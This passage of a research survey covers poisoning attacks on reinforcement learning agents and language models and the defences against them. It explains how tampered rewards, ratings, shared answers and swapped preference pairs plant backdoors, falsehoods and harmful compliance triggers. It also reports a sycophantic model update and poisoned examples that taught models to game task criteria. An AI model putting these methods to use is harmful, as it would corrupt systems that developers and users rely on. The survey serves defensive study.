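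An adaptive attacker has a greater advantage over a fixed rule in larger environments. A fixed rule can change the agent's behaviour in a state only once the agent gets there, and getting there by random exploration may take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of states. Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attacker uses rewards to guide the agent to a state where its policy should change, waits until it has learned the desired action there, and then guides it to the next such state. The proof that this is fast assumes the attacker targets only a few states.

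Over 100,000 steps on the five-state row, the agent's policy differed from the target on 9,430 steps under the fixed rule and on only about 30 under the adaptive attack. The comparison is uneven because the fixed rule could change each reward by only 0.2, while the adaptive attacker could change it by 1, ten times the penalty for a move. When both attackers had a limit of 2 and the row had 3 to 12 states, the number of off-target steps grew roughly exponentially with the number of states under the best fixed rule and linearly under the adaptive attack. At a limit of 0.1, adaptive attacks did no better than fixed ones. Seeing the table therefore mainly helps an attacker who can also make large changes.

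### Attacking agents in unknown environments

Zhang and colleagues' attacker also knows how the environment works, which is unrealistic for a complex task. Sun and colleagues drop this assumption and attack deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. Their attacker intercepts each batch of experience before the agent trains on it, but can poison only a limited number of batches and change each by only a limited amount.

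To choose which batches to poison, the attacker simulates the next update with the clean batch and again with a poisoned version, then compares the resulting policies. It gets the most from its poisoning budget by choosing the batches where the two policies differ most. The attacker also trains a second network on the agent's true rewards to estimate the agent's actual performance, and uses that estimate to design the poison.

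Sun and colleagues tested their poisoning attack against four learning algorithms in five simulated environments, ranging from balancing a pole to making a two-legged robot run. It reduced the agents' rewards more than random changes did, and choosing when to attack reduced them further in almost every case. The attack also worked, though less well, when the attacker knew the learning algorithm but not the network's parameters. An attacker who could switch between altering states, actions and rewards did much more damage than one limited to a single type.

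In two of the environments, they also forced agents to keep moving right. An older attack that altered observations mostly failed at this because it aimed only to make the desired action more likely than the alternatives. These agents choose actions at random according to their probabilities, so an agent that gives the desired action a probability of 51% still does something else 49% of the time.

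Xu, Zeng and Singh object in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that Sun and colleagues' attacker needs to know the learning algorithm, see whole batches in advance and do more computing than the agent. Their own attacker sees only the current state, action and reward, and knows neither the algorithm nor the environment.

This attacker generates a random policy, which avoids having to find a bad one. One attack forbids actions by penalising the agent whenever it acts much as the random policy would. In a maze, this makes one direction at each junction look bad. If that direction is the only way out at any junction, the agent never learns to escape. The other attack imposes actions by penalising any that differ from the random policy's, so the agent learns to behave randomly. In both cases, the agent soon stops taking the penalised actions, so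 the attacker rarely has to intervene.

Xu and colleagues ran the attacks in eight simulated environments. The table gives average scores for two learning algorithms, TD3 and SAC, on Hopper, a one-legged robot that learns over 600,000 steps to hop forward. A good policy scores about 3,500.

| Share of steps altered | TD3, random steps | TD3, forbidding actions | TD3, imposing actions | SAC, forbidding actions |
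|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3,580 | 3,443 | 3,452 | 3,463 |
| 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 | 3,072 | 3,335 |
| 1% | 3,482 | 159 | 963 | 2,220 |
| 2% | 3,021 | 23 | 1,501 | 55 |

Each score is for the best policy the agent reached at any point in training, so an operator could not have avoided the loss by restoring an earlier version. Altering more steps did not always do more harm. Results also varied by algorithm and environment, and the attacks failed in a few cases, such as against one algorithm that was learning to land a simulated spacecraft.

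The attack changed few rewards, but by large amounts. On Hopper, the penalty was 25 per altered step, while average rewards per step normally range from 0 to about 4. Xu and colleagues chose penalties above the normal range because smaller ones might not affect learning. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks* covers only denial of service, but *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to making the agent learn a policy the attacker chooses.

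### When a policy cannot be forced cheaply

*Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) proves that an attacker who can rewrite all the rewards of an agent that plans offline can always force a policy on it. The attacker changes these rewards only once. An agent that learns online keeps receiving rewards, so the attacker may have to keep changing them.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test of whether an attacker can make an online learner adopt a chosen policy while keeping total tampering sublinear in training time. The test applies to linear Markov decision processes, in which each action a in each state s has a list of d features, φ(s, a). The reward is the dot product φ(s, a)·θ, where θ is a list of parameters, and next-state probabilities are also linear in the features.

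The attacker looks for altered parameters θ† that make the target policy's action π†(s) better than every alternative by the largest possible margin ε:

maximise ε, subject to

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a,
- φ(s, π†(s))·θ† = φ(s, π†(s))·θ,
- ‖θ†‖ ≤ √d.

Q† is the value of an action under the altered rewards. The first two conditions apply to every state that the target policy visits. Under the second, the attacker leaves the rewards unchanged while the agent follows the target policy. The third limits the size of the new parameters. This is a convex programme, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The attacker can force the policy with a sublinear total change to the rewards exactly when the largest ε is positive.

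In the first two-action example, the agent learned a separate value for each action, so the attacker could lower one without changing the other. Suppose instead that both actions share a parameter θ = 1 and have features 1 and 0.5, so their rewards are 1.0 and 0.5. Keeping the target action's reward at 0.5 requires 0.5θ† = 0.5, so θ† must stay at 1 and the better action's reward is still 1.0. The target's largest possible margin is therefore 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5, and the attack fails the test.

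The attacker could ignore the test and penalise the better action anyway, but if the agent estimates θ by least squares, the total change to the rewards must grow in proportion to the number of steps. Least squares divides the sum of feature × reward by the sum of squared features, and the agent prefers the action with the smaller feature only if the result is negative. Each genuine reward for the target action adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the first sum. After 1,000 of them, the altered rewards for the better action would have to total less than −250, and after 100,000, less than −25,000.

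Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested the theorem on three simulated control tasks, each with a harmful target policy, such as making a running robot go backwards. Since real tasks are rarely linear, they trained a network to find features that made each task approximately linear. For each task, they collected 100 sets of features that their programme classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust.

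| Task | Attack succeeded when the programme predicted success | Attack failed when the programme predicted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 100% | 91% |
| Car on a hill | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test assesses a representation of the task, so the same task could come out as vulnerable or robust depending on the features. A task labelled "robust" is also less protected than the word suggests. The proof shows that one standard algorithm resists every attack in which the total amount of tampering grows more slowly than the length of training, but other algorithms might not. Attacks in which tampering grows in proportion to training can still be practical. For example, Xu and colleagues ruined a hopping robot's training by altering 1% of steps.

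An agent that resists being forced into one particular policy may also still be vulnerable to denial of service. Suppose the example with the shared parameter has a third action that has a reward of 0.2 and its own parameter. The attacker still can't easily force the action with a reward of 0.5, but can change the shared parameter from 1 to −1. The first two actions then appear to have rewards of −1.0 and −0.5, so the agent settles on the third, which is even worse than the action the attacker couldn't force.

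### Backdoors, world models and federated agents

An attacker can plant a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the states an agent sees in training and rewarding a harmful action whenever the trigger is present. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues write that training on an untrusted simulator can give attackers a practical opportunity to do this, and they cite TrojDRL and SleeperNets as examples of such attacks. TrojDRL can require more access than reward poisoning because its attacker may also manipulate the agent's actions.

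Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the state each action would lead to. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) poison such a model without changing any rewards. They first search for a model that predicts fairly accurately but leads the agent to plan badly. They then alter the recorded next states so that training on them produces gradients that push the agent's model towards the bad one, much as *Witches' Brew* matched gradients to make a model misclassify an image.

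The victim's world model trained on a million clean transitions, then fine-tuned on 5,000 more, 500 of which the attacker had altered. The table compares average scores under this attack and under random changes.

| Task | Clean | Random changes | Designed poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, running | 637 | 607 | 478 |
| Humanoid robot, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 |
| Two-legged "cheetah", running | 838 | 830 | 806 |
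| Robot arm, pushing an object | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 |

The designed poison lowered the four-legged robot's score by 25% but the cheetah's by only 4%, and on the pushing task it did less harm than random changes. The poison was hard to detect. On the pushing task, a detector that tracks prediction errors over time scored 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. Filtering out the transitions with the largest errors made the attack on the walking humanoid more damaging. Hu and colleagues suspect that the filter removed clean data instead of poisoned data.

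This attacker knows the model's initial weights and changes the model's internal representations of states instead of the raw sensor readings. Hu and colleagues also tested an attacker who changes raw readings and knows less about the model, but they describe that test as preliminary.

In federated reinforcement learning, agents train a shared policy, each in its own copy of an environment. Ma, Etesami and Rathi show in *Reward Poisoning on Federated Reinforcement Learning* that poisoning one agent's rewards can damage the shared policy. An attacker could buy a connected device, join the system and feed false signals to the device's sensors. In their analysis, the damage scales with the square of the permitted change to the rewards. A high learning rate or a small number of agents makes the system more vulnerable.

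### Defending the rewards

Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions have very different values, because both of their thresholds rise in proportion to the gap between those values. Multiplying every reward by ten would also widen the gap, but this would help only if the attacker's limit stayed the same. It would not stop a user from faking clicks, since each fake click would also count for ten times as much.

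A simple range check might block the penalties that Xu and colleagues used on Hopper, which were far larger than normal rewards. It would not block the first two-action attack if 0.5 is a plausible reward.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead calculates a safer policy from the poisoned rewards. If the defender does not underestimate the margin by which the attacker made the target policy look best, the new policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. This guarantee is only a minimum, and a poor policy can also meet it. In the two-action example, an agent stuck on the worse action earns the full 0.6 that its recorded rewards indicate. A second result limits the harm from the attack, but only under a further condition.

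A robust learner offers less protection when the attacker can choose which rewards to alter. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that adapt to a new task from their recent experience, and assumes the attacker gets to alter each reward with a fixed probability. If that probability were 10%, the attacker would have to subtract more than 4 from each altered reward to make the better of the two actions look worse on average. A learner that used the median reward for each action would ignore these changes. But the attacker in the first example alters every reward for the better action, so that action's median falls too.

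Xu and colleagues warn that testing a defence against weak attacks can make it look safer than it is. They found that the reward-flipping attack used to evaluate one robust learning algorithm was not very effective.

An operator with a trusted way to recheck rewards could sample them separately for each action. After a million steps in the first example, only 1,000 rewards are false, so a random sample of 100 from all the rewards has about a 10% chance of including a false one. If the operator instead checks 50 rewards for each action, all 50 for the better action will be false.

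## Poisoning language models through shared outputs and feedback

Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, in which the agent's action is a written answer. People or computers outside the developer's control may supply the answers, the rewards or both.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a huge body of text, then usually train it further in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which someone has marked the better one. Some developers train a reward model on these pairs and use its scores as rewards for the language model, often with an algorithm called PPO. Others use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected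 one. Developers can also use a program to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and reward the correct ones.

### Feedback that reaches deployed models

OpenAI trains ChatGPT further on users' conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026). It has also trained on users' ratings. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and validate their doubts and anger, as its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes. It began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward and weakened the main one. The episode shows that ratings can help change a model's behaviour for everyone, although no attacker was involved.

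Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward for Cursor's autocomplete model, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns p − 0.25 on average, so the model learns to show suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

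If honest users accept 30% of suggestions involving a certain code library, attackers who reject all of them would have to supply more than a sixth of the responses to push the acceptance rate below 25%. That would be impractical for a popular library but perhaps not for an obscure one. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated. Cursor also takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

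### One score for a whole answer

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a common way to train on answers that a program can check. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the program typically gives an answer 1 if its format and final result are right and 0 otherwise. Each answer then gets an advantage,

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

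If four answers receive rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training reinforces every token in the first two answers and discourages every token in the last two. If one of the correct answers begins with an irrelevant phrase, that phrase gets the same +1 as the reasoning. As in clean-label poisoning, the score is accurate, but the model also learns something unwanted.

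The phrase is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. If the answer containing it is the only correct one of the four, its advantage is 1.73. If all four are correct, each has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. An attacker therefore has the most influence early in training or on difficult questions.

### Poisoned answers from other machines

In decentralised GRPO, participants share the answers they generate, and each trains its own copy of the model on all of them. Exchanging text takes far less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) name INTELLECT-2 and SAPO as examples of decentralised training in *Hail to the Thief*, though they knew of no active system that paid its participants.

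Robust aggregation is hard to adapt to this setting. A server could discard answers with unusual rewards, but early in training those include the rare correct answers that are most useful for training the model.

In tests by Blagoev and colleagues, one of the four participants was an attacker who supplied 25% of the answers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on mathematics or coding problems. The attacker's answers earned full rewards but contained extra content, which the honest participants' models learned to copy.

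| What the attacker adds | Effect on honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% of outputs within about 40 iterations | Stops it | Stops it |
| A false sum (2 + 2 = 5) | Success rate of about 90% | Fails | Works only after about 50 iterations |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | In over 50% of outputs | Stops it | Stops it |
| Unnecessary length | Outputs more than twice as long | Fails | Fails |

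The last attack is a form of denial of service because longer outputs make the model more expensive to run. In models with 3 billion parameters, most attacks took longer to succeed, but the lengthening attack had a greater effect.

In these tests, the attacker knew the correct answers, but the phrase and lengthening attacks worked about as well when the attacker guessed each answer by taking the model's most common one. How the participants divided the work mattered more. When they all contributed answers to the same questions, the phrase attack failed if the attacker's share was very low. When each participant chose questions and wrote the whole group of answers, the false-sum attack lost little strength as the attacker's share fell. In that setup, the attacker also controls the answers that the poisoned ones must outscore.

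The first defence, the token check, requires each token to be among the model's own 50 most likely tokens at that point. This works only if all participants have the same weights. It failed to catch the false sum, probably because "5" is plausible after "2 + 2 =".

In the second defence, a separate model with 14 billion parameters judges each answer, and rejected answers earn no reward. The judge must write out its criticism before deciding. With this step, it accepted about 4% of a sample of answers containing the planted phrase, compared with 86% without it. But with this step, it also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions from an established data set.

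The long answers passed both checks because the attacker had selected them from the trained model's own correct answers, so their tokens were plausible and they contained no mistakes for the judge to find. A length limit would help, but the right limit depends on the task, and one that is too low would cut off legitimate solutions to hard problems. None of the attackers in these experiments tried to evade the defences, so even the successful checks might fail against an attacker who knew about them.

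### Ratings from ordinary users

A chatbot user can write prompts and rate responses but cannot supply the responses. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts and ratings are enough to teach a model a falsehood. Their attacker uses prompts that lead the model to state the falsehood about half the time, then gives those responses a thumbs-up. The model has to state the falsehood sometimes for the attacker to have something to reward, but if it always did, training would have little left to reinforce.

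After a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them poisoned, its share of false answers to multiple-choice questions about invented things rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial news, 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones raised the rate from 34% to 73%.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 5,000 ratings, up to 40% of them poisoned, the model did not repeat the invented facts or false news. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were poisoned, it repeated them in 16% of answers. By contrast, 200 poisoned ratings were enough to make the model skip a standard security check in 60% of its coding answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already tends to do is easier than teaching it a new fact.

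Most of these results come from KTO, a method that trains directly on individual ratings. With DPO, the rate of false answers was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The 11% is far below KTO's 65%, although Hillel and colleagues call the DPO results comparable to KTO's.

Developers may also use ratings less directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the training of conversational models in production, built models to predict users' thumbs-up ratings. Users often gave these ratings at the end of a conversation, where polite phrases and flattery are common. It rejected the predictions as a direct reward and used them only as additional scores when ranking candidate answers. Poisoned ratings could still affect that ranking, but an attacker would have less control over the result.

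### Swapping stored preferences

Someone with access to a stored preference set can poison it without interacting with the model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can swap the preferred and rejected answers in a pair but cannot add or rewrite anything. It analyses DPO for a model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of fixed features.

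In this model, a swap changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, where β is a constant in DPO's loss. This change does not depend on the current weights, as with flipped labels in the toy malware detector, so the attacker can look in advance for a small set of swaps whose effects add up to the desired change.

One swap changes the gradient by at most 2β. If the clean data pull the model away from the attacker's target with a gradient of length 2, and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least ten swaps. The number needed may be higher, and Yang, Xu and Lai prove that no small set of swaps works if their individual effects are too weak and point in very different directions.

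On real preference data, their methods found a set of 7 swaps among 50 pairs that worked. They also tested 10 swaps among 401 pairs, or 2.5%. However, they had chosen the targets so that this many swaps would be enough. The tests show that an attacker can find an efficient set when one exists, but not how many swaps it would take to plant a harmful behaviour in a full language model.

Experiments on larger models give mixed results. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), poisoning 2% of preference pairs made models that process images and text give misleading answers about healthy food. The success rate was 97% and 87% for two models from one family but 48.5% for a model from another. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of preference pairs. The models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to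 their answers to new prompts. One possible reason is that DPO only trains a model to rank the preferred answer above the rejected one, which does not necessarily make the model likely to write it.

### Poisoning two training stages

Later training can make earlier poison look harmless. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests containing a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked after supervised fine-tuning, but clean preference training almost eliminated it. Poisoning the preference data with the same trigger brought it back. The table gives results for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained with DPO.

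| Poisoned share of refusal examples in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

The 0.5% and 1% are shares of different data sets, although Sanderson and colleagues describe combining them as a better use of a 1.5% budget. The 0.5% is a share of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse harmful requests, so it amounts to about 22 examples, or 0.09% of all the fine-tuning data. A few poisoned examples in the first stage can therefore noticeably reduce the number of poisoned pairs an attacker needs in the second.

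With a reward model and PPO, poisoning either stage alone had almost no effect, even when 5% of preference pairs were poisoned. Poisoning both stages worked on larger models, but the smallest was resistant. A clean round of DPO between the two poisoned stages largely suppressed the backdoor.

These combined attacks require one attacker with access to both data sets, or two attackers who coordinate. When Sanderson and colleagues simulated independent attackers with different triggers, the attacks showed no sign of strengthening each other. A developer can avoid poisoned preferences by training centrally with GRPO and using no outside preference labels. This requires tasks whose answers a program can check.

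### When clean data strengthens the poison

Hillel and colleagues found that adding clean data did little to weaken an attack, even though it lowers the poisoning rate. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned ratings. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can even be what makes the poison work.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, a "teacher" model instructed to answer only in German continued lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such unrelated output if it started from the same weights as the teacher. A "student" model trained on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users, without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the student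 answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the number task and the name always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with German. Training attributes the trait mostly to the task, which is a much larger part of each example than the name. Ordinary conversations do not contain the task, so the student answers in English. The clean lists show that the task also occurs without the trait, which leaves the name as the explanation. The share of the trait that appears in conversations mentioning the name is

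L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, and q is the similarity between the clean and poisoned tasks, from 0 to 1. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

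| Clean examples | Same task (q = 1) | Unrelated task (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The experiments broadly fit this pattern. Replacing the clean number lists with general instructions and answers reduced the rate of German to 0%, as did removing the names. The effect also appeared in a small image classifier, which has no teacher. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them "7". The classifier then misread 9.8% of other digits with the patch as 7s. After they added 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4, it misread 60.5% of them as 7s.

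A test with harmful behaviour gave a smaller effect. The poisoned examples showed a model gaming the criteria for a task when instructed to do so. After a student trained on 970 of these examples alone, 6.7% of its answers to unrelated questions under the same instruction were misaligned, meaning that they showed harmful aims or attitudes. When only 20% of the 970 training examples were poisoned, the figure was higher, at 15.7%.

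Clean data does not always have this effect. The German backdoor needed about 500 poisoned lists among 100,000 clean ones, and extreme dilution weakened it again. With 50,000 or more poisoned lists, one model learned the trait without any clean data. The language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and it is unknown whether larger ones behave the same way.

A suspicious batch of data may look harmless if an operator tests it by training a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify the source of the data, such as distinctive templates, before mixing batches, but they have not tested this.

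## Filtering, certifying and reversing updates

Poisoned data can look harmless when an operator tests it in isolation, so checking data on arrival is rarely enough. An operator can also limit how much each example changes the model, test the updated model before release, and undo an update that turns out to be poisoned.

### Filtering data on arrival

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, studied filters for logistic regression, the kind of model used in the toy malware detector. Their attacker knows the filter and the whole stream, and inserts examples to move the model to chosen weights. They call a filter's regime "easy" if a simple attack reaches those weights with few examples, and "hard" if no number of examples is enough. In the intermediate regime, attacks range from fast to impossible, depending on which examples the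 filter accepts.

Training on an example moves the weights in the direction of its feature vector if the label is "malicious" and in the opposite direction if it is "benign". The attacker therefore needs examples that pass the filter and move the weights towards the target weights. A filter that only limits the length of the feature vector allows every direction, so it is always in the easy regime. A tighter limit slows the attack but also rejects more genuine data.

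The Slab filter checks where an example lies along the line between the centres of the two classes. Suppose malicious files centre on 3 and benign files on −3, and the classifier has no bias term. To reverse the classifier, an attacker needs examples labelled malicious below 0 or examples labelled benign above 0. If the filter accepts only files within 2 of their labelled class's centre, every accepted example pushes the weight in the right direction, so the attack is impossible. If it accepts files within 4, the attacker can submit an example labelled malicious at −1, and the attack is easy.

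In tests on four data sets, the Slab filter could stay in the hard regime while accepting 70–80% of clean examples. But it restricts movement along only one line, and an attacker who wants the classifier to miss a single file may not need to reverse it. Wang and colleagues left targeted attacks to future work. They also assumed that the operator had clean data for calculating the class centres.

Even a well-chosen filter may discard 10–30% of the genuine data. When the attacker supplied 10% of the stream, the model usually made the fewest errors with a filter that kept 70% or 90% of clean examples. Stricter filters slowed learning by rejecting more genuine data, and looser ones let in too much poison.

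A simpler filter rejects any example whose label has a low probability under the current model. Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019) set the threshold at 10% in *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*. Their attack poisoned about 10% of the training input and raised the error rate for classifying handwritten 6s and 9s from 12% to 25%. The filter stopped the attack completely.

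The toy detector shows the weakness of this rule. It gives the false "benign" label a probability of 12% at x = 2, so the poison narrowly passes the filter, and 5% at x = 3, so the filter rejects it. But the filter also rejects a correctly labelled malicious file at x = −3, because the detector gives it a 95% probability of being benign. When malware changes, such files are the most important ones to train on.

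Collinge and colleagues also combined a fast-learning model with a slow-learning one, using 200 separate examples to set the weight of each model's answer. The fast model had 92% of the weight before an attack and the slow one took over during it, which reduced the damage. The defense works only if the attack lowers accuracy on those 200 examples, which a targeted attack probably would not do.

Poison in language-model data is harder to filter because it may have no visible connection to the behaviour it teaches. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that poison can survive data-level defences, and its tests included a defender who knew exactly how the attack worked and what it targeted.

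### Limiting what one example can do

An operator can limit the influence of every example without deciding which ones are poisoned. Krum and the median do this for participants' gradients. The usual method for single examples is DP-SGD, originally a privacy method, which clips each example's gradient and then adds random noise to the batch's combined gradient.

The false label in the toy detector produced a gradient of 1.76 for the weight and 0.88 for the bias, with a total length of 1.97. Clipping the gradient to a length of 0.5 reduces these values to 0.45 and 0.22. One step then moves the boundary from 0 to 0.14 instead of 3.7, and the detector still catches the malicious file at x = 1.

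Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, found that the gradients of poisoned examples tend to be larger than those of clean examples and to point in different directions. DP-SGD, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise, halved the damage from random label flipping and stopped a targeted attack that used one poisoned image. When attackers could add more images, DP-SGD increased the number they needed. DP-SGD did little against a strong availability attack, which the researchers considered unrealistic.

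Noise is less useful against an attacker who keeps making small pushes in the same direction, as in PoisonedFL. These pushes add up much faster than random ones, so noise alone will not hide them.

This protection lowers the model's accuracy, because clipping and noise affect genuine examples too. Hong and colleagues saw benefits even with too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee. But against *Witches' Brew*, noise strong enough to stop most attempts also made the model far less accurate.

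### What certificates guarantee

A defence that stops known attacks may fail against a new one. A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) introduced a simple kind. The operator splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. An added or deleted example affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

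If the winning answer has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, the result is safe against k such changes whenever

V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

Each changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 500 models vote 400 to 100, the gap is 300, so no set of 149 changes to the training data can alter the answer. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition. The proof assumes that one bad example gives the attacker full control of a model, so it holds however the attacker designs the poison. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoor attacks, as long as the trigger would not fool the model without poisoned training data.

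The certified poisoning rates can be very low. On CIFAR-10, the original method certified at least half of the test images against nine additions or deletions. That is 0.018% of the 50,000 training images, whereas *Witches' Brew* altered 1%.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) adapted voting to language models. They certify either that an answer cannot change at all or that a particular harmful answer cannot replace it. Their largest test used 500 copies of a small model, each trained on 100 examples of calling software tools. For the median test case, an attacker needed at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the data set, to produce a different valid tool call.

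The voting system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. A certificate means that poison cannot change an answer, but the answer may still be wrong. Running all 500 models in turn on one processor increased the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. A version that trained only the last three layers was about six times faster, but its accuracy fell to 54% and its median certificate fell to 163 changes.

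Voting among models can make attacks less successful even when the poisoning exceeds the certified limits. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference data set. The most effective attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against a vote of 20 models.

A certificate that covers a fixed number of changes soon stops applying when data keeps arriving. If 1% of arriving examples are poisoned, the attacker reaches a limit of 249 after about 25,000 arrivals. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023) therefore measures attacks by how early they start and how long they last. Suppose 30 models each train on a different day's data and vote 25 to 5. An attack lasting nine days can change at most nine votes, so it cannot change the result, however many examples it includes. This defense requires reliable timestamps, and models trained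 on old data may vote badly on new malware.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify learners against an adaptive attacker who sees the model's whole history. Each arriving example has a fixed probability ε of being poisoned, and the attacker can choose any poison within a permitted range. For any function λ of the model's parameters θ, they prove that

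long-run average loss ≤ the largest possible value of [loss(θ) + E λ(θ_new) − λ(θ)],

where E is the expected value after the next update. The largest value is over all parameters and all permitted poison. The proof works because the changes in λ largely cancel out over a long run.

The formula is easy to apply to a learner that tracks an average by θ_new = (1 − η)θ + ηz, where z is the latest example and η is the learning rate. Let the true average be 0 and the loss be the displacement θ. Suppose a fraction ε of examples is poisoned, each with a value p of at most r. With λ(θ) = θ/η, the expected change in λ is −θ + εp. Adding the loss leaves εp, which is at most εr. If 5% of examples are poisoned and r is 10, the average displacement cannot exceed 0.5, regardless of what the attacker observes or plans.

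| | Voting certificate | Adaptive-attacker certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A particular answer stays the same, or a chosen harmful answer cannot appear | The long-run average loss stays below a bound |
| Attacker | Knows the data and training method, and fixes the poison before training | Watches every update and chooses each poisoned example in response |
| Poisoning rates in tests | 0.018% of the data set for half of CIFAR-10 images, 0.5% for the median tool call | 1–5% of arriving examples in image tests |
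| Models | Any classifier, and language models with extra steps | Averages and linear classifiers |

The guarantee behind the last column is weaker, so its higher rates do not mean stronger protection. In the image tests, Bose and colleagues bounded the loss over all ordinary images, which gives little information about the loss on one chosen image. They also assume that honest data keep the same distribution, so the proof does not cover concept drift. Extending the method to deep networks remains an open problem.

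Researchers are also certifying single models without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect poison could have during training. It never certifies an unsafe model but may fail to certify a safe one. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) eliminates such failures for standard training procedures, under stated assumptions.

### Testing the updated model

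Operators usually measure accuracy on held-out examples before releasing an update, but a targeted attack can pass this check because it may change only one answer. If one answer out of 10,000 changes from right to wrong, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 97.00% to 96.99%. The choice of test files alone typically shifts a result like this by about 0.17 points. If the attacker's file is not in the test set, accuracy may not change at all.

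A regression test compares the old and new models file by file. Suppose an update corrects 320 mistakes and introduces 300 new ones among 10,000 files. Accuracy rises by 0.2 percentage points, but the new model misclassifies 300 files that the old model classified correctly. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues, 2026) calls these errors "negative flips".

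Researchers updated malware detectors on successive three-month batches of Android apps, without any attack. With common continual-learning methods, an update typically made a neural network miss about 3% of the malware it had previously caught, and a linear model over 6%. If an attacker caused a detector to miss one more file, it would be hard to notice among so many ordinary errors.

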